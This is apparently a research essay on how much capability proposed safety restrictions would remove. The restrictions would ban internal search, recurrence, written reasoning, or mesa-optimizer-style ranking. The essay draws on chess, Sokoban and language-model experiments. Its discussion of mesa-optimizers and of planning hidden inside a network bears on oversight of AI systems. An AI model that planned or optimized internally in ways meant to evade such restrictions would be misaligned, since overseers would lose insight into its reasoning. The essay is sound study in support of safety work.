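When the pieces were shuffled, the network lost about 240 points relative to an opponent that searches. On Lichess, where it played people as well as programs, its ratings with and without shuffling were almost equal. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and openings, so unfamiliar positions weaken them too.

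The drop in performance against Stockfish suggests pattern recognition but doesn't rule out internal search. An internal search would need learned heuristics to choose and evaluate its lines, and those could fail in Chess960 even if the search itself worked. Hamrick and colleagues saw this happen with an external search in unfamiliar mazes. Horde is an even worse test because the network gets no information that Black's goal has changed. Mészáros and colleagues also didn't examine the network's activations, so their results don't show whether any look-ahead persisted in these variants.

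A decisive experiment would combine their method with the interventions on Leela:

1. Remove every example of certain tactical patterns from the training data, while keeping all the individual piece movements they involve.
2. Test the network on positions that it can win only with those patterns, and locate its representations of at least two competing lines.
3. Change only the network's evaluation of the final position in one line. A searching network should switch to the other line, including in patterns it never saw in training. A pattern recognizer should respond reliably only in familiar ones.
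4. Train a second network whose input states the goal, for example to win the game or to force the opponent to win. Then alter its internal representation of the goal and check whether its choices change to suit the new one in unfamiliar positions.

The third step tests whether the network compares candidates, and the fourth tests whether an objective guides that comparison. Both steps depend on finding the right representations, so a negative result could also mean that the researchers missed them.

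### Whether either account describes a mesa-optimizer

A network is a mesa-optimizer only if it chooses among candidates by ranking them against an internal objective. A network that relies on learned pattern recognition doesn't do this, however well it plays. Look-ahead along a single line doesn't qualify either, because it involves no choice among candidates. Scoring every legal move isn't enough, since any policy network does that, including one that works entirely from stored heuristics.

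Leela comes closest because it represents consequences, some evidence suggests it handles more than one line of play, and its value output, which estimates the chance of winning, could serve as an objective. But its policy doesn't consistently follow that estimate. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the one after the move the network chose. Those values came from separate passes on the later positions, so they may not have been available when the network chose. Even so, nobody has shown that Leela ranks its lines by an internal objective.

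The language models fit the definition less closely. A planned rhyme acts as a goal for one line of verse, and the model may hold two possible rhymes at once, but the experiments don't show that it ranks them by an objective. The short horizons that Xu and colleagues measured also make a long search within one pass unlikely in those models, though they could still search across many passes using a chain of thought.

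The fourth restriction therefore forbids more than mesa-optimizers. It would remove the look-ahead in Leela and the planned rhymes in Claude even if neither involves a search for the best outcome. A narrower rule, against ranking alternatives by an internal objective, would probably reduce capability less. But enforcing it would require distinguishing such ranking from other kinds of look-ahead, which isn't yet possible with these experiments.

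## Networks trained with and without internal recurrence

Researchers have trained a small recurrent network and a network without recurrence on the same levels of the puzzle game Sokoban. Comparing the two is the closest available approach to a direct test of denying a network internal search. Nobody can yet read a complete planning method out of the weights of a chess or language network, but researchers have come much closer with the recurrent Sokoban network.

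### A Sokoban player with no planner attached

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets, but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained several kinds of network on levels with four boxes. Their main design, the DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), stores a set of numbers for every square of the grid and updates them mostly from neighbouring squares. DRC(3,3) runs its three layers three times (three "ticks") before every move, so each move gets nine consecutive layers of computation. The stored numbers carry over to the next move.

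The agent has no search program and no built-in model of the rules. It gets a reward for each box on a target, a larger one for finishing, and a small penalty for every step, and it learns by policy gradient. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels. Hamrick and colleagues' MuZero agent learned nothing in Sokoban unless tree search supplied its training targets, so its failure without them probably came from the training method, not the game.

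DRC(3,3) also behaves as if it plans. It still solved over 90% of levels with seven boxes, while DRC(1,1), with one layer and one tick, solved fewer than 80%. When Guez and colleagues trained both on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, and DRC(1,1) did 33.5 points worse. But good heuristics might produce the same behaviour, so later researchers looked inside the network.

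### A planning algorithm in the weights

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict from the agent's activations which direction it would next push a box off each square. Together, these directions form routes from boxes to targets. To test whether the routes guide the agent, the researchers built 200 levels in which one box could reach its target by a short or a long route, and edited the activations to favour the long one. With edits to the third layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 81% of the time, compared with 4% for random edits of similar size.

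Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the plan without needing probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square, and 59 of them are "path channels" that describe future movements. A high value in a "box right" channel means that the agent intends to push a box on that square to the right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes for the same square. It builds a route as follows:

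1. Start. The picture of the board activates path channels on squares next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Extend. At each update, the weights copy activation to the next square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour going straight, so a route turns mainly when something blocks it.
3. Prune. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these values back along a blocked route and erase its last squares, and another route can then grow from an earlier junction.
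4. Choose. Where two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

In one large level, a route growing back from the target went straight at a junction and ended at a wall. Negative values spread back from the wall, and the route then grew the other way from the junction until it met the route coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They found the same main components in four more networks trained from different random starting weights.

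The researchers also measured how much the agent relies on the path channels. Before each move, they set these channels' stored values to zero and let the network recompute them from the current board. The solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Zeroing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, so the difference isn't mainly due to the number of channels.

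The percentages above are relative to the original solve rate. The network comes from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), where it solved 76.6% of medium levels. Erasing the path channels lowers the solve rate by about 44 percentage points, to 32%, while erasing the other channels lowers it by about 8 points.

### Does the network search?

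Taufeeque and colleagues interpret this algorithm differently in their two papers. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, because they found no sign that it holds several complete plans and compares their values. In 2025 they called the same network a mesa-optimizer. On this reading, the strength of activation along a route serves as its score. Targets raise the score, obstacles lower it, and the choosing step keeps the route with the highest score.

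The network's learned standard for choosing routes also differs from the training reward. The reward penalizes every step, but the path channels don't represent a route's length. The network normally chooses short routes because they connect first. When the researchers gave it a 13-square route and a 7-square route, each missing two squares, it chose the longer one.

This network fits the definition of a mesa-optimizer better than Leela does, since it develops competing routes, rejects those that fail and keeps one. But the only objective anyone has found in it is a local preference for routes that connect. The way it selects routes also has fixed biases, such as favouring down over right in a tie, and the team can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. No one yet knows whether it ranks plans for the whole level.

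### The same levels without recurrence

The 2024 paper also reports results for a ResNet, a feed-forward network that chooses each move from the current board and stores nothing from earlier moves. It has 3.07 million weights and 27 main layers, compared with 1.29 million weights and nine main layers per move for DRC(3,3). (Guez and colleagues listed 52.6 million weights for their own ResNet, but later confirmed that some of their published counts were typos.) Both networks trained on the same 900,000 easy levels. The table shows the percentage of new levels that each solved.

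| Training steps | Easy, ResNet | Easy, DRC(3,3) | Medium, ResNet | Medium, DRC(3,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8 | 95.4 | 18.6 | 47.9 |
| 500 million | 93.1 | 97.9 | 39.7 | 66.6 |
| 1 billion | 95.4 | 99.2 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| 2 billion | 97.9 | 99.3 | 59.4 | 76.6 |

At the end of training, the network without recurrence was 1.4 percentage points behind the recurrent DRC on easy levels and 17.2 points behind on medium ones. It needed a billion steps to reach about the level that the DRC reached in 100 million. The gap on medium levels had been 29 points at the first checkpoint and was still closing, so longer training might have narrowed it further.

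Recurrence may not account for the whole gap. To build the medium set, Guez and colleagues selected levels that a one-layer DRC, with its memory reset before every move, had failed ten times. The set therefore favours networks with memory. The same memoryless agent solved about 95% of easy levels, which suggests that most of them need little planning over several moves.

The DRC's layers also differ from the ResNet's in other ways, and recurrence alone is not enough to perform well. In Guez and colleagues' tests, a recurrent network that discarded the grid layout solved only 74% of easy levels, while a plain feed-forward network that kept it solved 92%. Their fairest comparison used a feed-forward network with size and computing needs similar to the DRC's, on the simpler task of finding a way through a 32×32 grid of obstacles. After 10 million steps, the DRC solved 99% of these grids and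 the feed-forward network 90%.

Guez and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the DRC's two kinds of recurrence. DRC(9,1) runs nine different layers once per move, so it keeps its memory between moves but has no repeated ticks. On medium levels, it learned more slowly at first than the DRC with repeated ticks but finished ahead, with 94% against 91.5%. Repeated ticks reduced the number of weights needed but gave no lasting advantage over extra layers. The ResNet also has many layers, so its lack of memory is a more likely cause of its lower score.

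### Extra time to think

Memory lets the DRC benefit from waiting. In the 2024 paper, making the agent stand still for six steps at the start of a medium level raised its success rate by 4.7%. That is either 4.7 percentage points or, if the figure is relative to 76.6%, about 3.6 points. Bush and colleagues found that DRC(9,1) solved an additional 5.3% of medium levels after standing still for five steps. Waiting can't help the ResNet, because it always computes the same answer from the same board.

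The DRC also learned to gain time by walking in circles, mostly within the first five steps of a level, even though every step reduces its reward. Its plan improved about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments otherwise, and forcing it to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. A rule that limited computation per move but allowed memory would therefore not limit planning very effectively, since an agent can spread its planning over several moves.

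An external search program can still add to what the network does internally. On the hardest levels, DRC(9,1) solved 80% in less than 48 minutes of computing. A tree search guided by the much smaller DRC(1,1) solved 94% but took ten hours.

The Sokoban results also show that an ablation can exaggerate the capability lost under a ban. Erasing the path channels of a trained DRC lowered its performance by about 44 points, while the ResNet, which never had a memory, ended only 17 points behind the DRC. Unlike a network that loses a component after training, the ResNet could learn to work around the restriction as it trained. Its larger size may also have helped.

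### Planning without recurrence

The ResNet's activations contained information about future box pushes, so its remaining ability did not come from stored reactions alone. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on these activations in 1,000 medium training levels, 59.9% of which the ResNet solved. The probe predicted the directions of future pushes with an F1 score, which counts both missed and false predictions, of 84.5 out of 100. The DRC's probe scored 86.4, though on harder levels. The ResNet's probe was still about 80% accurate for pushes 50 steps ahead.

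The ResNet builds this plan within one forward pass. Probes on single layers improve from the early to the middle layers, but the plan gets no better over later moves because the network computes it again from the board at each move. Bush and colleagues found the same pattern in a 24-block ResNet. Its routes for the boxes became clearer up to about the tenth block and those for the agent up to about the sixteenth, so the network may plan the boxes' routes first and then the agent's.

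In one level, the first block of this network assigned two boxes to the same target, and later blocks sent one of them to a different target. Editing the planned routes also changed the agent's behaviour, especially when the edits were made in the first block. Bush and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. In two of the four levels they illustrate, the network had no successful plan by its tenth block.

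The most important Sokoban result for a proposed ban is that removing recurrence lowered performance without removing planning. The third restriction therefore reduces capability but leaves in place the computation that the safety proposal is meant to prevent. The 17 points also don't measure the effect of the fourth restriction, since nobody has trained a Sokoban network known to lack look-ahead within a pass.

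### Looped language models

Most language models already pass information from one word to the next through attention, so adding recurrence changes them less than it changes a ResNet. The most widely measured design is the looped model, which runs a shared block of layers several times before producing each word. Its advantage depends on whether the comparison fixes the number of weights or the amount of computation, as *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026) points out. A looped model uses more computation than a model with the same number of weights whose layers are all different, and it has fewer weights than such a model if both use the same computation.

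Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a looped model called Huginn, with 3.5 billion weights, on 800 billion tokens. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), Huginn's scores on reasoning benchmarks improve with more loops, up to 50, when it uses about as much computation as a model with 50 billion weights. This comparison doesn't measure performance. Each loop also adds to the delay before every word, and in standard implementations the memory needed for earlier text grows in proportion to the number of loops.

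*CHASE* (2026) compares looped and ordinary versions of two common designs, Mamba-2 and LLaMA-2. The looped versions predict text better than ordinary models with the same number of weights. When computation is equal, ordinary models with 24 different layers predict text best, although the looped models' average scores on practical tasks are similar and sometimes higher.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, turned the comparison into a formula. They trained 116 small models that each apply 20 layers per token, with the shared block run once, twice, four or eight times, and fitted the prediction error L to

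L = E + A(N₁ + r^φ N₂)^(−α) + B D^(−β).

Here N₁ is the number of weights used once, N₂ the number in the shared block, r the number of loops and D the amount of training text. The other letters are fitted constants. The constant φ measures how much running a block again helps, from 0 if it adds nothing to 1 if it is as good as adding a new block. The best fit was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Running a block four times is therefore worth about as much as giving it 1.9 times as many weights, but takes four times the computation of running it once.

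In the paper's example, a model with 410 million weights and four loops performs like an ordinary model with 580 million weights but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion. The table gives the penalty when each design uses its best size for a fixed amount of training compute.

| Loops | Weights, compared with an ordinary model of the same width | Extra prediction error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
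| 2 | 61% | 0.03–0.06 |
| 4 | 41% | 0.05–0.08 |
| 8 | 31% | 0.09–0.12 |

An extra error of 0.05 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 5% less probability on average. The penalty for four loops was 0.061 nats in a run with about 20 times the largest budget in the main experiment, so it did not disappear with scale. The penalty depends on the design. A common training shortcut, which computes corrections only for the last few loops, lowered φ to 0.38, while passing several parallel streams of information between loops raised it to 0.65.

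A ban on looping wouldn't hurt text prediction at a fixed training budget, where the ordinary model would do slightly better anyway. The ban would matter more on a device with little memory, where a developer can't add weights. It might also matter for reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons at equal computation in which looped models did worse on factual knowledge but matched or beat ordinary models on reasoning benchmarks. This is plausible, because storing facts takes weights, while solving a problem with many steps takes repeated computation.

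These experiments also keep the number of consecutive layers equal, so they measure the effect of sharing weights, not of losing depth. Even at equal depth, though, an ordinary model can't run for longer on a harder question unless it writes more text. *Parcae* (2026) uses a third kind of comparison, which fixes the number of weights and the training computation, so models with more loops train on less text. Schwethelm and colleagues object that these models then need more computation for every word when in use.

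### Puzzle models and hidden thoughts

Researchers have also taken an interest in recurrence for solving puzzles, where the answer often depends on many small deductions. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) belongs to the same line of work as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model, two small networks from 2025 that repeatedly refine an answer. A high puzzle score from such a network doesn't measure the value of recurrence by itself, because the training data and method also contribute. Measuring that value would require a comparison with a feed-forward network of similar size, trained on the same puzzles in the same way, as in the Sokoban experiments.

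Other designs, such as Coconut, carry hidden results from one token to the next instead of looping within a single token. The model in *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) feeds the top layer's result for one token into the computation for the next, and can insert extra "thought" tokens to gain more steps. These designs resemble the DRC's memory between moves more closely than looping does. The penalties measured for looped models therefore don't apply to them, and banning hidden state between tokens could reduce capability more than banning loops.

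## Language models answering with and without written reasoning

The second restriction would stop language models from writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Researchers measure the effect by comparing a model's score when it answers at once with its score when it reasons in writing first. As with the chess engines, this comparison shows only the effect of banning written reasoning when the model is used. A ban that also covered training might lower scores further, because many current models practised written reasoning during training.

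### Large gains in mathematics and logic

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answering. In these papers, chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

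They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. Symbolic tasks are those that fit an agreed formal system, such as sorting words or applying rules of logic. "Soft reasoning" questions, such as murder mysteries, rely on common sense and ordinary language but take more than a simple inference.

| Type of task | Direct answer | With chain of thought | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
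| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

The figure for mathematics is probably too low. One of its four datasets is GPQA, a set of difficult four-choice science questions on which nearly every model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, with or without a chain of thought. If the four datasets count equally, leaving out GPQA raises the gain from about 28 points to 37.

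Much of the gain from written reasoning on knowledge questions also comes from calculation. Sprague and colleagues sorted the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Questions where one appeared accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from reasoning. On the rest, direct answers were almost as accurate as answers with reasoning.

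These models date from 2024, and most wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to. The strongest of these models gained more than average from written reasoning on soft reasoning tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.6% to 75.7% and GPT-4o from 65.9% to 74.0%, both about four times the average gain. The small average gains outside mathematics may therefore understate how much a ban on written reasoning would reduce a more capable model's performance.

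### Newer models with reasoning switched off

Developers now train models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and many models have a switch that turns this "thinking" off. A model may still reason in its answer when thinking is off, so a comparison that relies on the switch alone can underestimate the effect of banning written reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) therefore distinguishes several degrees of suppression. The mildest only turns thinking off, stronger ones add instructions to give no explanation, and the strongest writes the opening of the answer for the model, leaving only the result to fill in.

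In agent tasks, where a model works through a series of actions, the effect of turning off written reasoning ("thinking") varies. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that the model HY4-Preview passed 23 of 45 coding tasks with thinking on and 18 with it off. Each setting was run only once, so the gap of five tasks could easily be chance. For another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, turning thinking off hurt performance in one harness (the program that gives the model its tools and returns the results) and made little difference in two others.

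An agent may need less explicit reasoning because its commands and their results stay in the text. It can run a test, read the error message and try again, which spreads the work over many passes even with thinking off. A ban on written reasoning that still allowed this would probably reduce agents' capability less than a ban on all intermediate text.

Reasoning seems to help factual recall more reliably in models trained to reason. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that it consistently helped such models, from the Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5 families, to retrieve facts they had stored. Prompting models without that training to reason gave mixed results for Gemma 3 and modest gains for GPT-4.1. The model families also differ in other ways, so training may not fully explain the difference.

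Reasoning doesn't fix every weakness. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B judged sources that gave either valid or impossible statistics. Turning reasoning on didn't make any of them better at distinguishing the two.

The evidence on longer free-form answers comes from the older models. Sprague and colleagues asked them to plan a response before giving it, and another model graded only the response. With planning, the average share of good grades across the 14 models rose from 71.5% to 72.3%. One small model, Qwen 2 7B, fell from 69.9% to 46.2%, while the other 13 gained 2.7 points on average.

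### 907 competition problems

The cleanest test of direct answering in mathematics is Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025). Greenblatt first tried well-known problem sets, but Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 Anthropic model, solved 80% to 90% of those problems without written reasoning and did no worse on the harder ones, which suggests it had memorized answers. Greenblatt therefore collected 907 less familiar problems, about 600 of them from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school competition, and most of the rest from Hungarian high-school contests.

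Each prompt showed ten solved examples and then the problem. For the Anthropic models, Greenblatt also wrote the word "Answer:" at the start of the response, so the model had to continue with the number. Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of the problems without written reasoning and 90.6%, about twice as many, with 12,000 tokens of it.

Two problems of similar estimated difficulty show what a model can and can't do without written reasoning. In the first, the model must count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has 7 possible partners, the next free one has 5, and the next has 3, which gives 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. Opus 4.5 got this right without writing anything down.

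The second problem gives a triangle with sin A = 3/5 and cos B = 5/13 and asks for cos C as a fraction p/q, then for the product pq. A solver has to find cos A = 4/5 and sin B = 12/13, combine them as

cos C = (3/5)(12/13) − (4/5)(5/13) = 16/65,

and multiply 16 by 65 to get 1,040. Opus 4.5 got this wrong. The triangle problem has more steps that depend on earlier ones, though two examples can't show that this is why it failed. The model solved about half of the problems in this range of difficulty.

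A second post, Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), expresses the results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. The estimated horizon for answering mathematics problems directly was 3.5 minutes, doubling every nine months. At that rate, it would reach an hour in about three more years. The human times are uncertain, because Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students.

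### Why meaningless tokens help

Greenblatt also found that a model answers more accurately if the prompt contains useless text after the problem, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. Repeating the problem several times has a similar effect. The table gives the share of the 907 problems that each model solved without written reasoning.

| Model | Problem once | Problem five times | Problem once, then counting to 300 |
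|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.1% | 39.4% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 22.4% | 20.8% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.1% | 13.9% | 12.9% |

A transformer runs its layers at every position in the text, including positions that hold filler. Each filler position can attend to the problem and process part of it, and the position that produces the answer can then use the results. Filler therefore allows more parallel computation but adds no serial depth.

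One of Greenblatt's arithmetic problems shows how much of a calculation can happen in parallel:

(77 − (−56)) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × (−68))),

where // means division rounded down. One position can work out 77 + 56 = 133 while another works out −35 × 23 = −805. But the next results, −27, then 1,836, then −1,901 and finally 2,034, each need the one before. Extra positions can help with the first part and with splitting up a large multiplication, but they can't shorten the sequence. On a set of such problems, ten copies of the problem raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46.2% to 60.4%.

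Repeating a problem also helps because every word in the second copy comes after a complete statement of the problem. In these models, a word can draw only on the text before it, so the model processes the rest of the first copy without access to the question at its end.

The content of the filler hardly mattered for Opus 4.5. It scored 50% with rows of dots and 51% with 300 words of meaningless Latin, which fits the idea that the benefit comes from extra computation. However, Greenblatt didn't examine the networks' activations, so we can't tell from these tests what the models compute at those positions. Filler also lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on the arithmetic problems from 53.2% to 31.8%, even though repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%.

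These gains are compatible with the Necessity theorem of He and colleagues, because a trained model can perform well below a task's ceiling, and filler may bring it closer. A developer under the second restriction could use filler freely, since it contains no reasoning, but would recover only about 6 of the 45 points Opus 4.5 loses. Greenblatt estimates that repeats lengthen the time horizon by about 0.4 doublings, or about three and a half months of progress at nine months per doubling.

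### Erasing the chain

He and colleagues tested open reasoning models by letting each one write its whole chain of reasoning, replacing the chain with something else, and then forcing an immediate answer. They used three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, and Qwen3-32B. The test problems came from AIME 2024 and 2025 and from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

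Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 AIME. Without a chain of thought, the models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500, and the largest model solved the most. They may have recalled some of these answers from memory, since Greenblatt found strong signs that Opus 4.5 had memorized answers to the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from.

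When He and colleagues kept only the first part of Qwen3-32B's written reasoning on the 2024 AIME, the model's accuracy closely followed how often that part already contained the answer.

| Part of the chain kept | Answer already written there | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| First 50% | 38.3% | 33.3% |
| First 75% | 68.3% | 60.0% |

The model therefore did little in its last pass to finish an incomplete solution. Shuffling the sentences of a complete chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the model could still find the sentence that gave the answer. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain, even though the answer still appeared intact in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains.

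Like the ablations of the trained Sokoban network, these experiments may overestimate how much capability a ban would remove, since a model trained from the start to answer directly might do better. Opus 4.5, which Greenblatt tested, had also been trained to reason. Its score fell less, by 45 points, but the problems were easier than AIME and the model was much stronger.

### Tasks that reasoning harms

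Written reasoning lowers accuracy on some tasks. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues tested models on six kinds of task from psychology on which people do worse when they deliberate. Leading models did much worse with a chain of thought on three of them, and results on the others were mixed. The largest drop, 36.3 points, was between GPT-4o answering without written reasoning and OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, so part of the gap could come from other differences between the two models.

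Comparisons within one model show the same tendency. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of trick questions about everyday situations, extra thinking helped when a model's first reading of a remark was too literal and the answer depended on social context. It hurt on some questions about physics and wording, where it replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B was better at recognizing palindromes with thinking off, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well on simple letter operations with thinking on or off. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that, on questions about what other people believe, long deliberation was associated with failure and limiting it helped.

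Agents can fail in ways that single-question tests don't reveal. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that, with thinking on, tried to do a calculation itself instead of calling the code tool, which it used correctly with thinking off. In another case, the model reasoned that an online document must be inaccessible and gave up without looking for it.

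Written reasoning makes results worse on some tasks, but this does little to reduce the capability lost under a ban. A developer without restrictions can turn reasoning off for those tasks, so a ban improves results only where the developer can't tell in advance that reasoning will hurt.

### Execution or search

Banning written reasoning removes more than search, because a model can also use a chain of thought to carry out a fixed procedure, as in the cups problem. If most of the benefit of written reasoning comes from executing such procedures, banning only search would reduce capability much less than the experiments above suggest.

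Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. The model first writes a short program that expresses the solution. In one example, Courtney counted 48 people and Kelly thought this was 20% too high, so the program is 48/1.2. The model then gives the result at once, works through the program step by step, or passes it to a Python interpreter. On many datasets, having the program was not enough for a correct direct answer, which suggests that planning was not the hard part. Most of the gain came from working through the steps.

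The external tools usually did better still, so a developer who allowed short programs might recover much of the loss in mathematics. For the logic problems, though, the tool was Z3, an automated theorem prover that searches for a solution, so the first restriction would forbid it.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed planning from the task. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words, then a list of words whose numbers the models had to add up. If "apple" is 12, "river" is 7 and "chair" is −40, the answer for these three is −21. The instructions specify every step, so the model has no alternatives to compare.

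When answering directly, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion weights, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, couldn't handle more than six words with at least 80% accuracy. With written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 handled over 100 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If each word is one step and each step succeeds independently with probability p, a model completes H steps with probability p^H. Reaching 80% therefore requires a p of about 96.3% for 6 steps and about 99.99% for 2,176.

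The limit of six was observed in these 2025 models and has not been proven to hold in general. Sinha and colleagues point out that addition can be done in parallel, so a model trained for this task might go further in one pass. Still, the result shows how much written steps can help on a task that requires no search. Taking a majority vote over several attempts, which uses more computation without lengthening the reasoning, helped only marginally.

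Reasoning models also explore alternatives. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes their reasoning as a loop of proposing possible paths, developing one and checking it, which matches the definition of search. To see how often this happens, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues had GPT-4o label 15,282 responses from 15 small open models, only some of which were trained to reason at length (*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, 2026).

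The reasoning models considered alternatives in 22% to 52% of responses, depending on the test, compared with 4% to 18% for the other models. They corrected themselves in 21% to 55% of responses, compared with 3% to 15% for the others. On MATH-500 and a broad knowledge test, both groups broke problems into explicit steps about equally often, in roughly 90% of responses. Training models to reason therefore seems to add search and correction to the planning they already did.

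Nyandwi and colleagues tested whether these behaviours correlated with accuracy. They sampled eight responses from Qwen3-4B to each of 250 MATH-500 problems, then compared responses to the same problem with and without each behaviour. In the reasoning version of the model, accuracy was 4.8 points higher for responses that considered alternatives and 26.7 points higher for responses with a self-correction.

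These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a ban on search alone would lower accuracy on such problems. If the differences were causal, preventing models from considering alternatives, which occurred in at most 52% of responses, would lower accuracy by up to 0.52 × 4.8, or about 2.5 points, and preventing self-correction would lower it by up to 0.55 × 26.7, or about 15 points. Self-correction counts as search when a model abandons one approach for another, but not when it fixes an arithmetic slip. Both figures are far below the 52 to 60 points that other small and medium-sized models lost on MATH-500 when He and colleagues erased the whole chain.

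The estimate could easily be wrong because it rests on correlations. A model may be more likely to consider alternatives when an attempt is going badly, which would make the behaviour look less useful than it is. GPT-4o also had the correct answer while labelling, which may have influenced its labels. A model trained under the ban might also learn to avoid errors that models now have to correct.

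A bigger limitation is that these tests require little search. MATH-500 problems usually have a standard method, and adding up a list has only one. Sprague and colleagues tested almost no long-horizon planning. On an open research problem, where most approaches fail and nobody knows beforehand which will work, a model that could only try its first idea might lose far more than 15 points.

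## How performance grows with thinking time

Testing a model with written reasoning on and off gives only two points on the curve of performance against thinking time. Developers can also choose how much computation a model uses on each question, so a partial restriction, such as a cap on the length of the chain of thought, could reduce performance much less than a complete ban.

A system can use more thinking time in three main ways. The model can write a longer chain, in which each step can use the results of earlier ones. It can make many separate attempts, from which a program picks one answer. Or a second network, trained as a judge, can score unfinished solutions while a program extends the promising ones and drops the rest. The first restriction would rule out the judged search and picking the best of many attempts, but it would allow a single long chain, even one in which the model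 tries and rejects several approaches. The second restriction would rule out the long chain.

### The curves of 2024

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12% for the older GPT-4o. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%.

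OpenAI also published a chart of o1's accuracy rising steadily with thinking time. As Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out, the horizontal axis is logarithmic. If T is the amount of computation, a straight line on such a chart means

accuracy = a + b log₁₀ T,

so every tenfold increase adds the same b points, and each extra token adds less than the one before. The expense mounts quickly. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results*, o1 took 70 hours on 400 puzzles that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes.

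In the same year, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared the methods at equal budgets. They used a Google model, PaLM 2-S*, on 500 competition problems. Their judge estimated after each step how likely a solution was to end in the right answer, and it guided a beam search:

1. Sample N possible first steps.
2. Score each one with the judge.
3. Keep the best N/M of them.
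4. Sample M continuations of each, which makes N again, and return to the second step until the solutions are complete.

On small budgets, beam search clearly beat sampling N complete answers and having the judge pick one. On larger budgets, up to 256 answers, its lead shrank, and it often did worse, probably because the search had found solutions that the judge scored too highly. Some of these solutions ended in repetitive, uninformative steps, and others were only one or two steps long. A version that looked several steps ahead before scoring, the method closest to Monte Carlo tree search, generally did worst for the same amount of computation. No method helped much on the hardest fifth of the problems.

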